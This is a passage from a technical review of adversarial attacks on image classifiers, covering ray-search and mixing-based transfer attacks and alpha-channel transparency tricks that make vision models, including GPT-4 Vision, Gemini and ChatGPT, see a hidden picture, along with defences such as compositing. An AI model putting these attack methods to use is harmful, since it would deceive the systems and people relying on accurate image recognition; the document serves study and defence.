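Starting beyond the decision boundary can also expose weaknesses that gradient attacks miss. The attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) blends the source image with nearby training images from the classes that the network ranks next after its prediction. It uses bisection to find where each blend crosses the boundary, then refines that point with white-box access. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, so the attack can compute the nearest boundary point in a region, and it repeats this for several hundred regions.

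On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the best of the gradient attacks left accuracy at 53.6% with an ℓ2 budget of 2, even though one of them was PGD with 10,000 random starts. The attack that starts from blends left it at 3.2%. The network had been trained only against ℓ∞ changes, so its weakness to ℓ2 changes is less surprising than the gradient attacks' failure to find it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack did about as well as the attack from blends. The attack from blends also differed from the gradient attacks in both its starting point and its method of refinement, so starting from blends may explain only part of its advantage on MNIST.

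### Searching for the best direction

A plain blend moves the source image along a straight line, or ray, towards the target image. Several recent attacks instead search for the direction of the ray. For each direction, the attacker measures how far the source image has to move before its label changes, then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. A target image, such as a photograph of a ship, can supply the first direction.

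Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, speed up this search with momentum. They keep part of the ray's earlier changes in direction and estimate the gradient at the direction it is heading towards rather than its current one. In their own tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the method used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier attacks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds information from substitute models, which makes the method more like ordinary gradient attacks.

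*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents an untargeted attack that searches a discrete set of possibilities for the shortest distance to the boundary. *GuidedRay* (2026) deals with the harder targeted case, in which a poor first direction can waste thousands of queries.

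## Gradient attacks that use mixed images

An attacker who cannot send thousands of queries can compute a perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. Mixing other photographs into the input while computing the gradient can help it transfer. The attacker leaves these photographs out of the final picture.

### Why perturbations fail on other networks

A perturbation computed on one network often works only on that network. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) tested a targeted gradient attack with Inception v3 as the substitute. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of photographs when Inception v3 was also the target, but nine other convolutional networks gave the chosen label to an average of only 4.9% of the same pictures. The paper attributes such failures to overfitting. A network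 recognises a ship from many features, but the attack may concentrate on the few it found first in the substitute, and another network may hardly respond to those.

Untargeted attacks suffer less from this problem because they can push a picture of a dog across the boundary between "dog" and any other class. A targeted attack has to move the picture into the region of one particular class, such as "ship", and the position of that region varies between networks.

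### Admix

Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, compare creating a perturbation to training a network. A network that sees only a few training pictures may memorise them, so developers also train it on altered copies. An attacker can likewise compute the gradient on altered copies of the source image, so that the perturbation has to work on all of them. Earlier attacks resized, shifted or darkened the image, while Admix adds parts of other photographs to it.

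If $x_k$ is the attacked picture after $k$ steps and $x'$ is a photograph from another class, the altered copy is

$$\tilde{x} = \gamma\,(x_k + \rho\,x')$$

where ρ is the strength of the added photograph, normally 0.2, and γ sets the overall brightness. With ρ = 0.2, the copy is a plain blend with a weight of 1/6 (0.2 divided by 1.2), made brighter or darker. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick three random photographs from other classes and add 20% of each, separately, to the current picture.
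2. Make five versions of each mixture, with γ set to 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.
3. Compute the gradient of the true label's loss for all 15 versions, with respect to $x_k$, and average the results.
4. Combine this average with the gradients from earlier rounds, and move every pixel value of $x_k$ by 1.6 brightness levels according to the sign.

After ten rounds, no pixel value can differ from the source by more than 16 levels, which is the budget ε. The added photographs affect only the gradient.

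For example, a pixel might have a value of 0.80 in the dog photograph and 0.20 in an added ship photograph. Its value is 0.84 in the brightest mixture given to the network and 0.05 in the darkest. In the final picture, the pixel lies between 0.74 and 0.86, and the ship's value is not added to it. A blending attack with a weight of 1/6 would set the pixel to 0.70 and leave the ship visible at a sixth of its contrast.

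Unlike a blending attack, which uses the ship photograph to pull the classifier towards "ship", Admix adds photographs from random classes and still computes the loss with the dog's own label.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in its untargeted form on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception v3 as the substitute model and ε = 16/255. SIM, the baseline in the table, uses the five brightness levels but no added photographs.

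| Network tested | SIM (no mixing) | Admix |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the substitute) | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 69.4% | 82.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 67.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.7% | 75.2% |
| Inception v3 (ens3) | 32.5% | 39.0% |
| Inception v3 (ens4) | 30.7% | 39.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 (ens) | 17.3% | 19.2% |

Mixing added 12 to 14 percentage points on the ordinary networks and 2 to 9 on the last three, which had undergone ensemble adversarial training. With a single substitute, Admix did worse on those three than HIT's drawn circles did at the same ε, but HIT's pattern had been chosen to suit those networks.

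Admix computes 15 gradients per round and SIM computes five, so some of Admix's gain could come from averaging more gradients. That cannot explain all of the gain, because Admix with one added photograph computes the same number of gradients as SIM, and Wang and colleagues report that the success rate rose on every network as they went from no added photographs to three.

The gain was smaller when the attack already used other methods. With four substitutes, random resizing and smoothed gradients, the attack without mixing succeeded on 87% to 91% of images on the three adversarially trained networks. Mixing in the photographs raised this to 90–94%.

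The original mixup formula, which developers use in training, worked badly in an attack. It lowered the success rate on the substitute from 100% to 71.8% and barely changed the results on other networks. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because mixup can let the second photograph dominate and also mixes the labels. Correcting either fault improved the results, and Admix, which corrects both, did best.

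The Admix paper suggests that the added photograph helps by moving the picture closer to a decision boundary, where the gradient gives a better direction for the attack. As a check, the paper also tests pasting in opaque patches of other photographs instead. Pasting helped on ordinary networks, though less than Admix did, and was worse than SIM on adversarially trained ones. This result fits the explanation, but pasting also hides part of the original picture, which could interfere with the gradient for reasons unrelated to the decision boundary.

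### Mixing features in targeted attacks

Targeted attacks gain much less from Admix. Byun and colleagues measured a targeted success rate of 7.1% without mixing and 13.6% with it for attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, also at ε = 16/255. The untargeted rate in the table above is 82.6%, although the two versions of the attack differ in some settings.

Their own method, Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), mixes inside the substitute network. The attacker first passes a batch of unaltered photographs through the network and stores the activations of its deeper layers. During the attack, each of these layers has a 10% chance per round of mixing its current activations $f$ with stored ones, $f^c$:

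$$f' = (1-a)\circ f + a\circ f^c$$

This is the blend formula again, with a separate random weight $a$ between 0 and 0.75 for each channel of the layer. The stored activations may come from the source photograph or from another photograph in the batch. Activations from the source photograph of a dog pull the network back towards "dog", and activations from a photograph of a cat pull it towards "cat". The perturbation has to make the network output "ship" despite these pulls, so it cannot depend on only a few features.

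Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM) also learns its disturbances. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, write the aim as

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{\Delta}\; L_T(x;\Delta)$$

where $L_T$ is the loss for the target label and Δ is a small change to the substitute's internal activations. The attacker adjusts the picture to make "ship" more likely and adjusts Δ to make it less likely. Adversarial training has the same structure with the roles exchanged. FTM gets both gradients from one pass through the network and also mixes in stored activations as CFM does. A version called FTM-E attacks two separately disturbed copies of the substitute at once.

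The table gives average targeted success rates at ε = 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, each with its own target label. The averages exclude the substitute model. All the attacks randomly resize the image and take 300 steps. The times are for ResNet-50 on one graphics card.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to nine convolutional networks | ResNet-50 to five transformers | Inception v3 to nine convolutional networks | Inception v3 to five transformers | Seconds per image |
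|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 44.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| Admix | 53.5% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 1.5% | 3.6 |
| CFM | 72.0% | 21.8% | 32.9% | 8.9% | 1.4 |
| FTM | 75.1% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| FTM-E | 77.4% | 29.8% | 46.2% | 15.3% | 2.9 |

Mixing features helped much more than mixing pixels and took less time. Byun and colleagues ran Admix with only one brightness level to make the two kinds of mixing easier to compare. Learning the disturbances added a few more points. On the convolutional networks, the choice of substitute mattered about as much as the method, since the attack without mixing did nearly as well from ResNet-50 (44.0%) as FTM-E did from Inception v3 (46.2%). The method mattered more on the transformers, where the same two attacks scored 5.7% and 15.3%.

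An attacker can also combine substitute models. When Liang and colleagues used ResNet-50 and Inception v3 together without mixing, their attacks succeeded an average of 30% of the time against ten other networks. Using FTM-E with darkened copies of the image raised the average to 70%, but each image took 43 seconds instead of three.

On CIFAR-10, CFM raised average targeted success over nine networks from 57.6% to 89.3%, and Admix raised it to 65.4%. CFM's largest improvement was on DVERGE, a set of small networks trained to have different weaknesses. Success on DVERGE was 14.9% without mixing, 18.4% with Admix and 59.3% with CFM. The budget was again 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10.

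CFM can work without a second photograph. Byun and colleagues tested a version that mixed in only the source image's own stored activations, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the substitute and ten networks that are hard to fool as targets. Its average success rate was 55.7%, compared with 61.9% when the activations could also come from other photographs and 37.0% for Admix. Most of CFM's advantage over Admix therefore comes from disturbing the network's features, and the content of other photographs adds about six points.

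### Mixing inside a rectangle

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, mix pixels within a random rectangle only, so that the rest of the object stays intact while the attacker computes the gradient. If $M$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, the altered copy is

$$\tilde{x} = x_1 + \alpha\,M\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

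where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are randomly rotated, scaled or cropped versions of two pictures in the batch. This is the formula for a semi-transparent patch, with α = 0.5. The patch disappears after the gradient computation. The attacker repeats this with 25 different sets of rectangles and transformations per step.

The attack also uses a loss that lowers the true label's logit directly and a term that favours smooth perturbations. The tests used untargeted attacks with ε = 16/255 on satellite pictures of 42 kinds of ship and 20 kinds of aircraft. With ResNet-34 as the substitute, the attack succeeded on 90.4% of aircraft pictures on average, compared with 52.0% for Admix.

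A further test on the aircraft pictures shows that little of that difference comes from the rectangles. The last three columns use the new loss and differ in how the images are mixed.

| Network tested | Original Admix | New loss, no mixing | New loss, Admix mixing | New loss, local mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 49% | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 31% | 56% | 58% | 67% |

On ship images, local mixing scored one to seven points higher than the attack without mixing. It also did better than Admix in most comparisons, usually by a small margin.

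### Perturbations that contain the target

If a perturbation has to work on many networks, it should depend on features they share, some of which may be visible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) tests this by averaging perturbations computed on many networks for the same photograph. Averaging tends to cancel noise specific to one network, leaving features that people can recognise. Targeted perturbations more often add features of the target class, while untargeted ones more often mask features of the source.

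This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's earlier finding that none of their digit perturbations was recognisable. They looked for the smallest change that would fool a single network, so nothing in their method favoured shared features.

The choice of substitute indirectly supports the same idea. When Byun and colleagues replaced the ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially on very small changes, CFM's average targeted success on the five transformers rose from 22% to 51%. Adversarially trained networks have gradients that follow visible parts of objects, and perturbations computed on them evidently work better on other networks.

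Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (AAAI 2026), describe a targeted perturbation as implanting features of the target class. They argue that its success depends on how complete these features are and how much of the picture they cover. In one example, ResNet-152 classified a photograph as "trench coat" with certainty, but when the buttons were hidden, its top prediction changed to "lab coat", with a probability of 0.80. Adding sea lion patches to the photograph gave "sea lion" a probability of 0.87, and adding more raised it to 0.99. These patches are ordinary picture content, so the example shows how a network responds to object parts, not what perturbations contain.

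The more direct evidence comes from perturbations made by three generators, which are networks trained to turn a photograph and a target label into a perturbation. Liu and colleagues compared the perturbations' features with the average features of real pictures of the target class and found cosine similarities between 0.61 and 0.67. It is hard to judge how high that is without a figure for random noise or for the wrong class. In the example pictures from their own generator, TGAF, the perturbation for "barometer" includes a pointer, and the one for "fig" includes several figs.

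TGAF uses an image generator to sketch the target class, then combines features of the sketch and the source photograph. During training, it hides random blocks of the perturbation, so the remaining blocks have to contain complete features. The table shows average targeted success on nine networks other than the substitute, with ε = 16/255 and eight target classes. The "Everywhere" attack builds on CFM and optimises each picture separately, and CGNC is an earlier generator.

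| Attack | Substitute Inception v3 | Substitute ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack on the target logit | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Everywhere, with CFM | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| CGNC | 46.9% | 53.9% |
| TGAF | 61.4% | 59.1% |

TGAF has the highest average targeted success rate, 61.4%, of the attacks described here that use Inception v3 as the only substitute model. This figure is not directly comparable with FTM-E's 46.2% because the test networks and target labels differ. TGAF also requires the ImageNet training set, while the mixing attacks require only a substitute model and a few photographs.

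A perturbation that contains figs starts to resemble a faint blend, but it uses the perturbation budget far better. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 limits a plain blend to a weight of about 0.06. At that weight, the partial blends by Pesce and colleagues lowered a classifier's confidence by only five or six points. A generator can place the features where they affect the classifier most, exaggerate them and use the full 16 levels wherever that helps.

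Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, give their generator the same two inputs as a blending attack, namely a source photograph and a photograph of the target class. The second photograph steers the generator without becoming a layer of the picture. At several layers, the generator computes two maps from it, $a$ and $b$, and uses them to rescale and shift its own activations:

$$f' = (1+a)\circ f + b$$

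The training loss moves a substitute network's logits and internal features for the generator's output toward those for the ship photograph and away from those for the dog photograph. The change to the dog photograph must stay within ε. Li and colleagues report that their targeted attacks transfer better than those from earlier generators.

### What transfer costs in visibility

An attack needs a larger change to transfer to other models. With full access to Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner reached a random target label with an average ℓ∞ change of about 1.5 brightness levels. The attacks in this section allow changes of up to 16 levels, about ten times as much and four times the usual ImageNet limit. If every value of a 299 × 299 photograph changed by the full 16 levels, the ℓ2 distance would be about 32, the same as for a blend with a weight of 0.19.

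This is well above the two to four levels at which viewers in Sen and colleagues' tests noticed gradient patterns, so people would probably notice many of these perturbations. Liu and colleagues call the visual differences in their satellite pictures minimal, but they base this on example pictures.

Mixing attacks with the same norm limit can also differ in how visible their perturbations are, which the success rates above do not reflect. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares the success and visibility of 23 transfer attacks on ImageNet. A follow-up, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (2023), reports that visibility varies greatly among attacks with the same norm limit, and that attacks that transfer better tend to be easier to see. Some of the progress in transfer may therefore come from more visible perturbations. Comparing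 Admix, CFM and FTM at equal visibility would show how much of their advantage remains.

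## Image files whose transparency layer shows people and classifiers different pictures

In every attack described so far, people and the classifier get the same final picture. An attacker can also make a single file that gives them different pictures, by exploiting the way software reads partly transparent images.

### The alpha channel

Some image formats, including PNG, can store a fourth value for each pixel, called alpha, alongside its red, green and blue (RGB) values. A file that stores all four is an RGBA file. Alpha measures opacity, according to W3C's *PNG Glossary* (1996), though people usually describe it as transparency. A pixel is fully transparent when its alpha is zero and fully opaque when its alpha is at the maximum.

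To display an RGBA file, a program blends each stored colour with the colour behind the picture, a step called compositing:

$$v = o\,c + (1-o)\,b$$

Here $c$ is the stored colour, $b$ is the background colour and $o$ is the opacity, from 0 to 1. This is the plain blend formula with a separate weight for each pixel. Someone who blends a ship into a dog photograph saves the finished mixture, but an RGBA file stores the colours and weights separately, so each program that opens it does its own mixing.

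Most classifiers accept only three values per pixel, so the software that loads the file has to handle the fourth, opacity. The simplest way is to discard it and pass on the stored colours unblended. The table shows the effect on a grey pixel with a stored value of 0.20 and an opacity of 0.50.

| Treatment of the file | Resulting value |
|---|---|
| Composited onto white | 0.60 |
| Composited onto mid-grey | 0.35 |
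| Composited onto black | 0.10 |
| Alpha discarded | 0.20 |

*AlphaAnything* (2026) notes that different combinations of colour and opacity can produce the same composite. A pixel that looks like 0.60 on a white page could be fully opaque with a stored value of 0.60, or it could be the half-opaque pixel in the table. The stored colours can therefore form a ship while the composite shows a dog.

Opacity can only move a pixel from its stored colour towards the background, so on a white page the hidden picture has to be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel, and on a black page at least as bright. Each pixel's opacity applies equally to red, green and blue, so the attacker cannot set the three visible colours separately. This limits the attack to greyscale pictures and grey areas of colour pictures, such as the number on a speed limit sign.

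### The first demonstrations

McKee and Noever (2024), in *Transparency Attacks*, demonstrated the attack with pairs of small greyscale pictures. In one example, people see a passenger plane, but the stored colours show a mushroom cloud, and GPT-4 Vision described a mushroom cloud. As a control, they uploaded the plane picture without an alpha layer, and the model correctly described a plane at an airport gate.

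McKee and Noever tested a file concealing an Apollo 11 image and list sixteen models that recognised only the hidden picture. These include the classifiers ResNet-50, Inception v3 and ConvNeXt, the object detector YOLOv5, several captioning models and the image generator Midjourney. The range is wide, but most of the evidence consists of individual examples. McKee and Noever mention a large set of image pairs but give no success rate for any model.

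The attacker chooses which picture the model receives but cannot guarantee that the model will recognise it. In one example, three captioning models described a hidden picture of Ferrari's horse logo as a painting of a cow with a cross on it. In another, a picture of a baseball field concealed a mushroom cloud, and YOLOv5's top label was "volcano", with a confidence of only 6%.

McKee and Noever state two main limits. The hidden and visible pictures have to match roughly in tone, which can require manual tuning. The attack also depends on the background the file is displayed on, so a file made for a light background can reveal the hidden picture on a dark one. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2024), shows versions made for dark backgrounds and a success against Google's Gemini, whose predecessor Bard had proved harder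 to fool.

### AlphaDog

Xia and Chen's *AlphaDog*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, studied the same weakness on a larger scale. They made 6,500 attack images and examined 100 systems: 80 open-source and 20 commercial cloud services. They found that 98 discarded the alpha channel. The other two, Google's Bard and Cloud Vision, composited the picture onto black or white. In one example, people saw a speed limit of 20, but ChatGPT reported 75. In another, people saw Joe Biden, but Amazon's Rekognition service named Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence.

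In a small viewing test, all twenty participants correctly named the picture they were meant to see, and none noticed anything wrong. The paper does not state how many images each person saw or for how long.

Xia and Chen also compared how files look on white and grey backgrounds, since some common image viewers use grey. The mean squared error between the two views stayed below 0.08 on pixels scaled to 0–1, which they take as further evidence that people would notice nothing. But the median error between two unrelated photographs is only about 0.11, and a darker copy of the right picture could also reach 0.08, so the figure is weak evidence either way.

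Xia and Chen claim a success rate of 100%, with full confidence and no queries. They base this largely on the argument that a system that discards alpha receives the attacker's picture exactly as stored. They confirmed from source code that the open-source systems discard alpha, and they report testing two sets of 1,000 images on the 98 systems. They do not break down the results by system or compare the labels with those for ordinary copies of the hidden pictures. They tested file formats on the commercial services with a single cat-and-dog example.

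The researchers describe the hidden pictures as clear and unmodified, but their method darkens them so they don't show through on grey backgrounds. Classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary pictures, so the attacker's chosen label cannot appear every time over a large, varied set.

*AlphaDog* compares the attack with earlier ones only in prose. Xia and Chen note that the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and similar methods need many queries, but they did not run any of them on the same images. The slides for their talk also list FGSM among black-box attacks that need many queries, but FGSM needs no queries to the target when it uses a substitute network.

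The most similar attack is the image-scaling attack, which hides a small picture inside a large one so that it appears only when software shrinks the file. Both attacks exploit how software prepares the image, not the network itself. However, an image-scaling attacker has to find out how the software resizes images, while most of the systems in *AlphaDog* handled alpha the same way.

### Video

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to video. Many video players use a black background, so the hidden video has to be brighter than the visible one. WebM can store an alpha channel but MP4 cannot, and converting the file to MP4 by discarding alpha would show the hidden video to everyone.

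The researchers combined greyscale versions of driving videos from KITTI, a standard dataset, and tested five object detectors, which draw boxes around cars, people and other objects, on the combined videos. They measured how much these boxes overlapped the labelled boxes for each source video, dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover.

| Detector | Average overlap with hidden video | Average overlap with visible video |
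|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 52% | 9% |
| YOLOv8 | 47% | 9% |
| YOLOv11 | 49% | 9% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 33% | 7% |

Yi and colleagues report a success rate of 100% because the hidden video was always the closest match among 21 candidates. This shows which video the detectors received, but not that they found every object in it, because the score averages over the boxes a detector draws and missed objects do not lower it. They also do not report the detectors' scores on the original hidden videos, which would show how much the loss of colour and contrast matters.

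In a second test, closer to ordinary classification, the researchers made 6,660 combined clips of human actions and gave them to Open-VCLIP, a model that labels videos.

| Label | Top prediction | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the hidden video | 71.56% | 90.68% |
| Action in the visible video | 0.06% | 1.83% |

The paper states that the model ranked the hidden label first in over 90% of cases, but its results show that figure only for labels in the top five. The rate is 71.56% by the definition of targeted success used for the other attacks. The visible video had almost no influence, as one would expect if the model never received it. The remaining failures are probably ordinary classification errors, some of which the changes to the hidden video may have caused.

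Yi and colleagues also show three examples in which Gemini 2.0 Flash described the hidden video. In one, it recognised knitting but noted that the picture quality made the exact stitch hard to identify.

### Why these rates cannot be compared with PGD's

Suppose a file shows people a dog, but its stored colours form a ship. If the software that loads the file discards the alpha channel, the classifier receives the picture of the ship, and "ship" is the correct label for its input. The error is in the software, which gave the classifier a different picture from the one people see.

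Unlike PGD, an alpha-channel attack has no perturbation budget, because the classifier's input can differ from the visible picture as much as one photograph differs from another. In this respect, the attack resembles a blend with a weight of 1.

An alpha-channel attack also hardly distinguishes robust classifiers from ordinary ones. If the software discarded alpha and the hidden pictures were as easy to classify as ordinary test pictures, the attacker would get the chosen label about 95% of the time on RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 94% on its most robust one. The robust network would resist the attack slightly more often only because it is slightly worse at recognising pictures. AutoAttack, by contrast, separates the two networks sharply.

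The attack has the practical advantage of needing no queries, because an attacker who can replace the classifier's input does not need to know where its decision boundary lies. The attacker does have to guess correctly how the software treats alpha and what background the image will be shown against.

### Compositing before classification

Noever and McKee argue that removing the weakness would require retraining models and changing their architecture. Compositing the file before it reaches the network is a much simpler remedy. The classifier then receives an ordinary three-channel picture of the dog, and its weights stay the same. Yi and colleagues recommend this for video, using a black background to match common players.

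The classifier's background has to match the one that people see. In the example at the start, the same pixel had a value of 0.60 on white and 0.10 on black, so a classifier that always uses black can still receive a different picture from someone viewing a white page. Xia and Chen show that an attacker can exploit this mismatch. In *What is impact on the image embedding result*, a developer replying to githubusersel recommends compositing but warns that the right background colour depends on the image. A service that also has human reviewers could avoid the problem by compositing each file once and giving the result to the reviewers and the classifier.

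Xia and Chen instead propose a detector that composites each file onto 256 shades of grey and compares the range of brightness in each result with that of the stored colours. The two ranges hardly overlap in an attack file. The detector correctly sorted 1,000 ordinary PNG files and 1,000 attack files, but they do not report how many of the ordinary files were partly transparent. Opaque pictures are easy cases because they look the same with or without their alpha channel. Legitimate logos and icons with soft, transparent edges would be a harder test.

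Compositing does not remove gradient perturbations. An attacker can save a PGD-perturbed image as a fully opaque file, with $o = 1$ at every pixel, so the formula returns the stored colours unchanged, including the perturbation. Compositing also leaves an ordinary blend of two photographs unchanged when it is saved as an opaque file.

### What vendors have changed

In October 2024, Xia and Chen's university reported that they were working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on the problem, but it did not announce a fix (UTSA, 2024). Most of the results for commercial services in *AlphaDog* date from around the start of 2024, so those services may now treat transparent files differently.

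Some newer software already composites RGBA images onto a background. One example is vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, including models that accept images. According to vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs*, the background is white by default, and the operator can choose another colour. A forum post, *RGBA -> RGB default background color vs padding color*, describes the same treatment in Pixtral, a model that takes both images and text.

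vLLM had a related flaw in how it handled PNG files that mark parts of a picture as transparent with a data field called tRNS instead of a full alpha channel. In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) reported that vLLM converted these files to RGB without compositing them first, so overlays that people could hardly see became visible to the model. GitLab compares the flaw to AlphaDog but notes that vLLM already handled RGBA files correctly. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 4.8 out of 10.

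Snyk's *Interpretation Conflict Affecting vllm package, versions [0.11.0,]* (2026) classifies the flaw as an interpretation conflict, meaning that two parties read the same data differently. As of 18 June, the developers had added a fix to the main code but had not released it. vLLM's code documentation now includes a transparency check that covers tRNS as well as alpha channels. The fix changed how vLLM reads files and required no retraining.
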